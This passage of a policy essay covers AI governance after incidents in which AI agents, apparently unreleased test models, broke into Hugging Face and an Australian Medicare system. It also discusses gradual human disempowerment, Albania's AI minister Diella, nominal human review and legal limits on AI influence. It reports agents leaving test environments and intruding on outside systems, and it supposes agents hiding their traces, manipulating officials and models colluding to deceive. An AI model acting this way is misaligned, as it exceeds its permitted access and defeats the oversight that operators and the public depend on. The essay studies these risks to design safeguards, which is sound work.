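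These powers began 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They might not have applied even if they had begun earlier, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since the start of 2026. It makes developers report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's definition of such an incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as harm to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of damage, and nobody was hurt at Hugging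 Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks it was a mistake to settle for such a narrow law after the governor vetoed his broader one.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers had to begin registering in November. It follows California's closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

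| | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
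| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect such a company, so the state laws have to rely more on publicity and on the company's wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

Illinois took a different approach in 2026, passing the country's first state law to require independent safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could ask whether a company watches its models during tests, without waiting for an incident that meets a legal definition.

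The federal government has no comparable law. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can make companies hand over documents and can order them to stop unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

A day earlier, President Trump and six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some legal effect, because the FTC has often treated a company's broken public promise as deception. But the agency would have to choose to bring a case against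 companies that had made their promise to the president.

### Few powers used so far

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a company over either break-in or ordered one to withdraw a model. The FTC was investigating but might take no action. The Commission's powers were four months old, and cases against large technology companies often take years, so its lack of a decision is weak evidence of whether it will use them.

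Australian police did not open an investigation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police said nobody had formally reported a crime, and it says the agent broke no current law. Computer crime laws mostly cover people who intend to break in, and OpenAI says it did not intend this. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to close the gap so that nobody can claim they didn't know the computer was "loaded".

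One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which the Australian government is considering. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company whose employee or agent pays a bribe is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, and prosecutors don't have to show that its managers knew. Under a similar law for AI, a court would look at the company's precautions, which it can judge from emails and budgets, and would not need to decide whether a machine can intend anything.

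The government changed its mind quickly. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports that in July the minister responsible for AI, Andrew Charlton, still wanted existing agencies to handle AI safety under mostly existing laws. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator that would test models and impose penalties.

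Australia has accepted the recommendations but has not yet made them law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines, and sets no rule or start date. In September, Charlton hoped to introduce a bill before the end of the year. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027, and that until then companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

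The U.S. Congress that meets in January could create a federal duty to report incidents. OpenAI has told Australia's parliament that it would support such a duty there. A U.S. reporting law would therefore meet less resistance than the proposed ban on superintelligence, though the president could veto either.

### Two ways to read the incidents

Pessimists can find plenty of evidence in the incidents. The state was not the first to notice either break-in. OpenAI lost track of its own agents, and Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data from its tests. Lawmakers had written the laws with different incidents in mind. On 4 September, even the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent checks, because AI's progress was "likely to exceed the current speed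 of government action". They still wanted governments to act.

On the other hand, Hugging Face stopped its attackers within about three days. It used AI to spot the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI eventually found the Australian incident itself and reported it, although no law clearly required it to. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and told the Australian parliament it had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

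The companies also seem to have learned from the experience. OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said this allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, the time taken to notify a government fell within a few months from 83 days to about two. This is OpenAI's own account of one case, but it suggests that much of the original delay was avoidable.

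However, the optimists can count only the incidents that somebody found. If reviews of old records catch 80 percent of break-ins, four known cases suggest about one that nobody has found. If the reviews catch only 20 percent, there may be 16 undiscovered cases. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, and an agent that was good at hiding its traces would raise the true number while lowering the known one.

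The damage was also small. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, and a government can tolerate learning of a minor breach twelve weeks late. If the agent had switched off a hospital's computers, somebody would have noticed at once, but too late to help the patients. So the incidents are better evidence of how quickly people discover quiet intrusions than of how well they would handle a destructive one.

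These cases count against the version of the futility argument that says existing AI systems are already beyond the reach of law. Most of the delay came from a company that didn't read its logs, the lack of a duty to report, and an email address that few people watched, rather than from the agents' intelligence. All three problems can be fixed, though a superintelligence would be much harder to catch.

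### What would shorten the delay

In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI found the incident, 29 more before it wrote to the government, and 14 more before the government formally began a review:

54 + 29 + 14 = 97 days

The table shows how this total would have changed under two reforms, if everything else had stayed the same.

| | Days to discovery | Days to notice | Days to the review | Total |
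|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 14 | 97 |
| The company must report within 72 hours | 54 | 3 | 14 | 71 |
| Live monitoring finds the incident in a day | 1 | 29 | 14 | 44 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 14 | 18 |

A reporting deadline alone would have helped less than monitoring, because the deadline runs only from when the company discovers the incident. It could also give a company a reason not to look. OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, which would address this. Australia's review also recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. This makes sense as long as it doesn't protect companies from the consequences of bad precautions, since they would then have less reason to secure their test environments.

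A deadline also needs a clear trigger. California's would not have applied to the Medicare breach, just as it did not apply to Hugging Face. A better trigger might require a report whenever a model gets into an outside computer without permission, even if it does no harm. This would produce more reports of trivial incidents, but aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the next one may be a collision. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad, so a better trigger there could influence rules elsewhere.

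Outside evaluators could help before there is an incident to report. In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), and Amodei has proposed something similar. An evaluator at OpenAI in May who saw what the internal team saw might have warned somebody six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI's own staff saw a problem and still did not prevent it. An evaluator would need the right to contact a regulator without asking the company, and the regulator would need the power to pause the tests.

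The committee also wants security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This condition gives Australia influence only over companies that want to train there. OpenAI could run the next test in the United States, and the agent could still reach a server in Canberra. Smaller countries will therefore depend on the laws of the countries where the developers are, or on an agreement to share incident reports.

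If both reforms in the table were adopted, the government's own 14 days would become the longest part of the delay. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but the email went to a different inbox. An emergency number that companies had to use would cost almost nothing. Governments also need people who can understand such a message at once and know whom to call. Australia's AI Safety Institute was fully operational, but its staff didn't hear about the country's first known AI break-in until more than a week after the email arrived.

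Investigators will also need suitable tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. It had to use a Chinese model that ran on its own computers. A government that discovers this problem during an attack will lose hours, so governments should arrange access to a capable model beforehand.

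The easiest improvement may be to reduce the number of systems an agent could break into. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that in late September Australia ordered its departments to urgently check their outdated computer systems. Securing such systems would also protect departments against human hackers.

### Why speed will matter more

OpenAI's agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. A skilled human would typically have needed a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's sources. The email about the Medicare breach sat unread for nearly three times as long as that. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that assumptions about cyber risk can now become outdated in months instead of years. Burke said that the time between a weakness being discovered and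 being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

Automated AI research would add a second problem, because the systems themselves would change while officials were still responding to the last incident. If an agent's abilities double every *T* months, then during a delay of *D* months they grow by a factor of

2^(*D* ÷ *T*)

The 97 days in Australia are about 3.2 months. If AI abilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. If faster AI research cuts the doubling time to two months, the factor is about 3, and with a doubling time of one month, it is about 9. Over the 18 months that a legislature might take to pass a new law, the first two rates give factors of about 23 and 512. The larger numbers are not forecasts, since the need for chips and experiments would probably slow this growth. Even so, a law that responds to one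 incident may arrive too late for the next.

Regulators could get faster too. AI can read logs and draft reports, as it did at Hugging Face, and a machine can check an agent's every action while the agent is still working. Elections, court hearings and parliamentary votes would be much harder to speed up without losing their value. People should therefore make the slow decisions in advance. A legislature can decide now what an agency may do in an emergency, and let the agency update technical definitions without a new law each time.

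The law can also set what happens while officials are deciding. At present, a company can usually keep training until an authority orders it to stop, so every day of delay adds to the danger. The law could instead require training to stop when a model gets out of its test environment, and to resume only once an evaluator has approved the repairs. Regulatory delay would then cost the company money instead of leaving the public exposed. The rule would also stop many harmless runs. If a company carried out 1,000 runs a week and 1 percent of them set off false alarms, there would be ten unnecessary halts a week, and evaluators would need enough skilled staff to clear most of them within hours. Otherwise the company would soon have a good argument for switching the alarm off.

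## Keeping institutions and public debate in human hands

People could lose control of their institutions without any model escaping, by gradually delegating thousands of small decisions to AI. A rule that halts training after an escape would not apply, and no single delegation would raise an alarm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. A company could contribute to it for years without causing an incident that the law requires it to report.

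### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they depend on people. People influence these systems by doing the work as well as by voting and shopping, but the influence of their work is easier to overlook because it has never been absent.

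In the United States, labour income is about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to cater to people. Strikes would also lose their force, since an employer could replace the strikers with software.

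Kulveit and colleagues add that this could begin before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to become a translator, and a firm has little reason to train one. A few years later, the firm may have to use AI because it can't find a translator.

People might stay rich from shares or government payments while making fewer and fewer decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

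The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, because a sect that ruined its members eventually died out. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of unplanned spread, though it did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies then fell into the same persona easily.

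Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments to those of oil states, which can ignore their citizens because their money comes from elsewhere. A long general strike would ruin a government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing people's wages and purchases. If 90 percent came from taxing a few AI companies instead, the government could survive the strike. If it also policed the streets with autonomous drones, there would be no officers to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

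Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They don't think aligning individual AI systems would be enough, because each one could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

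For much of this process, power would go to other people rather than to AI. A government that crushed strikes with drones would still be a human government as long as its ministers could ground the drones. AI would govern only once nobody could overrule it, perhaps because nobody still working in the ministry understood what it did.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that speeds the process up. People who lose their jobs or influence usually organise and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail, and similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička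 calls this a "social singularity".

Recent events give him some support. When Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees favoured ceding authority to AI, the heads of the leading companies quickly rejected the idea. Australia's government changed its AI policy within months of a minor breach. But both events drew wide news coverage, which gradual delegation rarely does.

Conflict also doesn't guarantee that people will get their way. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811, the government sent about 12,000 troops against them, and the machines stayed. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance too, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that the future will be much less smooth than their account suggests. Whether resistance succeeds may depend on whether people act while they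 can still strike, refuse orders and withhold taxes.

A further objection is that aligned AI would help people defend themselves. A loyal AI adviser could warn a voter that an obscure bill would weaken her position and help her find others who oppose it. This is one of the better reasons for hope, but the companies behind the bill would have advisers too, and good advice can't replace lost bargaining power.

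### What authority Albania's AI minister had

Albania appears to have gone further than any other country in giving an AI a place in government. The AI, Diella, started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Tirana Times (2025) reported that in September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister overseeing all public procurement contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

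Diella was never legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among its members, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions, and an IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". The opposition still went to the Constitutional Court because it was unclear who would answer for the AI's decisions, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*.

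The government did plan to give Diella real work. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a system that would help draft a tender's terms, specify who may bid, set price limits and check the bidders' documents. A human expert would review each recommendation before it became official. People would have the final say, but whoever decides which companies may bid can often decide who wins, so the expert would have to examine the eligibility criteria closely.

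A year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the procurement agency said the project was still in development, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an inquiry by a network of investigative journalists, adds that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. The case still shows a weakness in the plan, which is that even if an AI may be impossible to bribe, someone can still bribe the people who choose its data and write its instructions.

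In November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

On this evidence, Rama has held the authority rather than Diella, and the AI's title has made that harder to see. Gradual disempowerment would look different, because ministers would keep their titles while an AI with no office made their decisions.

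### How human approval becomes nominal

Governments often promise, as Albania did, that a person will review what the AI recommends. This works only if there are enough people. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so

reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per decision ÷ 480

If an office makes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review, it needs 5,000 ÷ 480, or about 10 reviewers. If AI lets it make 100,000 decisions a day, it needs about 1,040. At €50,000 each, they would cost €52 million a year, and an office that bought the AI to save money may not want to hire them. If it keeps the original ten, each decision gets

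10 × 480 × 60 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.9 seconds

The reviewers can still click "approve" 100,000 times a day, and the records will list a person's approval for every decision. Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

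Even reviewers with plenty of time may stop paying attention, and staying alert gets harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes. At five minutes per case, one person reviews 96 cases in an eight-hour day. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer will see a mistake only about once every ten working days.

Reviewers also tend to trust the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got about 80 percent right when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

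In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) proposes a stricter form of approval, in which AI systems ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The AI would also have to make sure the person understood the reasons, by teaching them the background and perhaps giving them a quiz. If this took 30 minutes, 1,000 decisions a day would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days. Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow everything down, and he worries that regulators would use it to protect jobs. The proposal also leaves the teaching to the AI, so a manipulative system could give a misleading lesson and a quiz to match.

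Checking a random sample takes fewer reviewers. Ten reviewers can properly examine 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions each day. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, they will find about ten errors a day and can estimate the overall error rate. But if ten of the 100,000 decisions are disastrous, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. Sampling therefore suits decisions such as benefit payments, where officials can correct a mistake afterwards. For decisions that nobody can reverse, the law should require a full review and limit how many the office may make in a day.

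An agency can also test whether its reviewers are checking the AI's recommendations carefully. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a benefits office could plant 100 wrong decisions a month among the AI's recommendations. If reviewers caught only 20, the office would know that their approval was weak evidence that a decision was correct.

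### Rules against large-scale AI influence

Human review is one of several ways to limit AI's influence on voters and officials. The table lists seven kinds of rule and the point at which each would probably stop working.

| Rule | What it requires | When it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies mark AI-generated content, and automated accounts identify themselves | Already, against anyone willing to break the rule |
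| Ban on manipulation | Nobody uses AI to distort people's decisions through manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | When AI can persuade people just as well with what looks like honest advice |
| Proof of personhood | Each account belongs to a real person | When AI can cheaply recruit people to lend it their accounts |
| Reserved decisions | A person makes certain decisions | When people can no longer judge the AI's advice on those decisions |
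| No legal personality | An AI can't own property, sign contracts or sue in its own name | When AI can hold money outside the banks or find people to own things for it |
| Limits on a single model | Institutions don't all rely on one model | When different models make the same mistakes or cooperate |
| Practice without AI | Agencies regularly run essential services with the AI switched off | When the AI does work that no human staff could do |

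The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Since 2019, California has banned people from passing off bots as human to sell something or influence a vote. Such rules are hard to enforce. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum that forbids undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

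Honest labels may not make AI messages less persuasive either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and some saw no label. Most participants believed the labels, but the message was about equally persuasive in every group. Labels still help people who want to avoid AI content, and they let researchers estimate how much of it there is.

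The AI Act has also banned manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator must show that the system used manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm followed or was likely. No fine seems to have been made public yet, so there is little evidence of how well the ban works. It could be useful against a companion app that pressures lonely people into spending their savings, because victims, payments and design documents would provide evidence. It would be much less useful against political persuasion, because in the experiments AI's advantage came mostly from supplying many claims quickly, which human campaigners would also do if they could.

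Proof of personhood is meant to make it harder to fake a crowd online. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. A website can then confirm that an account holder is a real person and has no other account there, without learning who they are. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts on the site would have to rent 10,000 people's credentials. If each person charged $20, that would cost $200,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government or a rich AI company. The credentials also wouldn't stop real people from posting text an AI wrote for them.

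South Korea tried a cruder version in 2007, when it made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments. An official study found the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck the law down. Modern credentials would reveal far less, but a law requiring everyone to use them would still make anonymous speech depend on whoever issued them.

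### Limits on what AI can decide, own and replace

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing them a loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even if a bank employee formally decides. So a court can look at how a decision was made and disregard a nominal approval.

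This makes evasion harder, but it doesn't make the reviewers better at their job. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Reserving a decision for humans will therefore work longest where the decision doesn't depend on technical knowledge. Ministers can understand what postponing an election would mean and refuse to do it, even though few of them could check an AI's design for a power grid.

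Denying AI legal personality is easier, because the law gives it none today. Chesterman notes that in 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia and the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons", but he regards these as publicity stunts. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood. Businesses lose little when AI is denied personhood, since software already makes contracts for its users. If the software makes a mistake, the law holds the user responsible, much as it would for a slip of the pen.

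Such laws would keep an AI from owning land or a data centre in its own name and from asking a court to protect its property. But an AI that knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money without legally owning it. It could also pay a person to set up a company and follow the AI's instructions. Courts could then punish that person as the company's owner, but only if investigators identified them.

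Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes much further, arguing that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law altogether. He reasons that an algorithm isn't a legal person and punishment doesn't affect it, so its conduct is neither legal nor illegal. This is an overstatement, because a court can still punish the people who supply an AI with machines or accept its money, and legislators can fill gaps in the criminal law, as Australia plans to do.

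Veitch is more convincing when he argues that governments weaken themselves by building AI into their basic functions. He cites an executive at the software company Palantir, who announced in 2021 that the company wanted to be the "central operating system" of the US government. A government that depends on one supplier for taxes, health care and defence can hardly threaten to cancel the contract.

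Banking regulators already deal with this kind of dependence. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to assess how much they rely on any single technology supplier and plan how they would leave it. The danger became clear in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, while organisations that used other security software kept working.

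Using several AI models helps less than using several ordinary suppliers, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model is still useful because it will catch some mistakes and makes it easier to drop the first. But it would not protect against two systems capable of working together to deceive people.

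An agency is in the strongest position if it can work without AI, but that takes practice. In 2021, criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Even though staff remembered how to work that way, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to recover.

Such skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. Before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients. A few months afterwards, doctors working without it found them in only 22 percent. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The US Naval Academy responded to a similar risk in 2015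 by resuming lessons in navigating by the stars, in case satellite navigation failed.

A law could require hospitals, benefit offices and electricity companies to switch off their AI for a few days each year and keep essential services running. This would cost money, and patients might receive worse care on those days, so hospitals should begin with short exercises and keep the AI ready for emergencies. The exercises would keep a minister's threat to switch the AI off believable. They would stop working if the AI ran a system that no human could run, such as a power grid that only an AI understood. The law could forbid essential services from becoming that dependent, though this would make them somewhat less efficient.

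### Detecting manipulation or limiting the damage

Rules on disclosure, fake accounts and manipulation require someone to identify improper influence. This will get harder as AI improves, because the most effective persuasion may look exactly like good advice. Even if a regulator could reliably recognise improper influence, a free society would still have to decide how much persuasion to forbid.

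It is easier to limit what a persuaded person can give away. If the president has no power to dissolve parliament, an AI gains nothing by persuading the president to try, and nobody has to find out why the president wanted to. Similar limits apply to a voter who elects one representative out of hundreds, or an official who can approve payments only up to a certain amount.

Delays help too. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation disappeared within months. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. A campaign that suddenly raised support for an amendment would have to raise it again, and its opponents would have time to reply. An AI could keep talking to people throughout the delay, so delays work better against a short burst of influence than a steady one.

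Elections protect people when voters can later reverse the result. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of getting its way at each election. A policy that voters can repeal then has only a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five elections. Repeated elections have the opposite effect on a decision that nobody can reverse, because the AI needs to win only once. Even if its chance is just 5 percent each time, it has about a 64 percent chance of winning at least one of 20 elections. If it had to win two in a row, its chance over the same 20 elections would be under 5 percent. That last figure assumes the elections are independent, so it is too low if winning once makes it easier for the AI to win again. Irreversible transfers of power therefore need much higher barriers than ordinary laws.

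One way to prevent irreversible transfers of authority is to give every delegation an expiry date. A law that allowed an AI to settle tax disputes could end after four years unless parliament renewed it. Parliament could then take the authority back by doing nothing. Renewal can become a habit, however. The US Congress has repeatedly extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance power it passed with an expiry date, though each renewal forced a public debate.

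These safeguards could be too slow in an emergency, since a government that needs two votes and an election can't stop an AI that spreads overnight. The law can solve this by making it much easier to take authority away from AI than to give it. A single official might be able to suspend a system at once, while extending its powers would need the approval of both houses of parliament. An AI that manipulated the official could then only get a system switched off. That might still be dangerous if the system ran a hospital, which is another reason to practise working without it.

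### Whether people could be persuaded to remove the limits

A constitution can't protect people from themselves indefinitely, because people can change it. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz party and its small ally won 53 percent of the party-list vote and 68 percent of the seats, more than the two-thirds they needed to change the constitution. Within a year they had passed a new one without the opposition's votes. An AI system that could persuade most voters might achieve the same, and it could begin by persuading them that the safeguards were obsolete.

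This objection is correct, but it describes a much harder task for the AI than deceiving one official, which can happen in private and take an afternoon. Abolishing a two-vote rule takes a public proposal, a long campaign and the cooperation of hundreds of politicians. Opponents can object to losing the safeguard without proving that an AI is behind the proposal. Limits on what people can give away should therefore last longer than rules that depend on detecting manipulation. They would still fail against an AI that could take power by force, or one that could win over a large majority and keep it for years while other people and their own AI systems argued against it.

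The safeguards may be more likely to lose their effect than to be abolished. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still pass laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean. Parliament could then vote on a text twice, with a fair election in between, even though none of its members understood it.

Dividing power also works only if the people who hold it can disagree. Suppose a president, a parliament and a court each have a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous transfer of power to AI. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1 percent. If they all follow the advice of the same model, it could be close to 10 percent. Constitutional safeguards therefore depend on the rules about using several models and making sure people can still work without AI.

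Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence as it happens. Statisticians could track the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read comes from AI. A parliament could also count how often its members reject their AI advisers' recommendations, and how often members with different advisers reach different conclusions. If both numbers fell towards zero, the cause might be excellent advice rather than a loss of influence, and members could check by working without the AI for a month.
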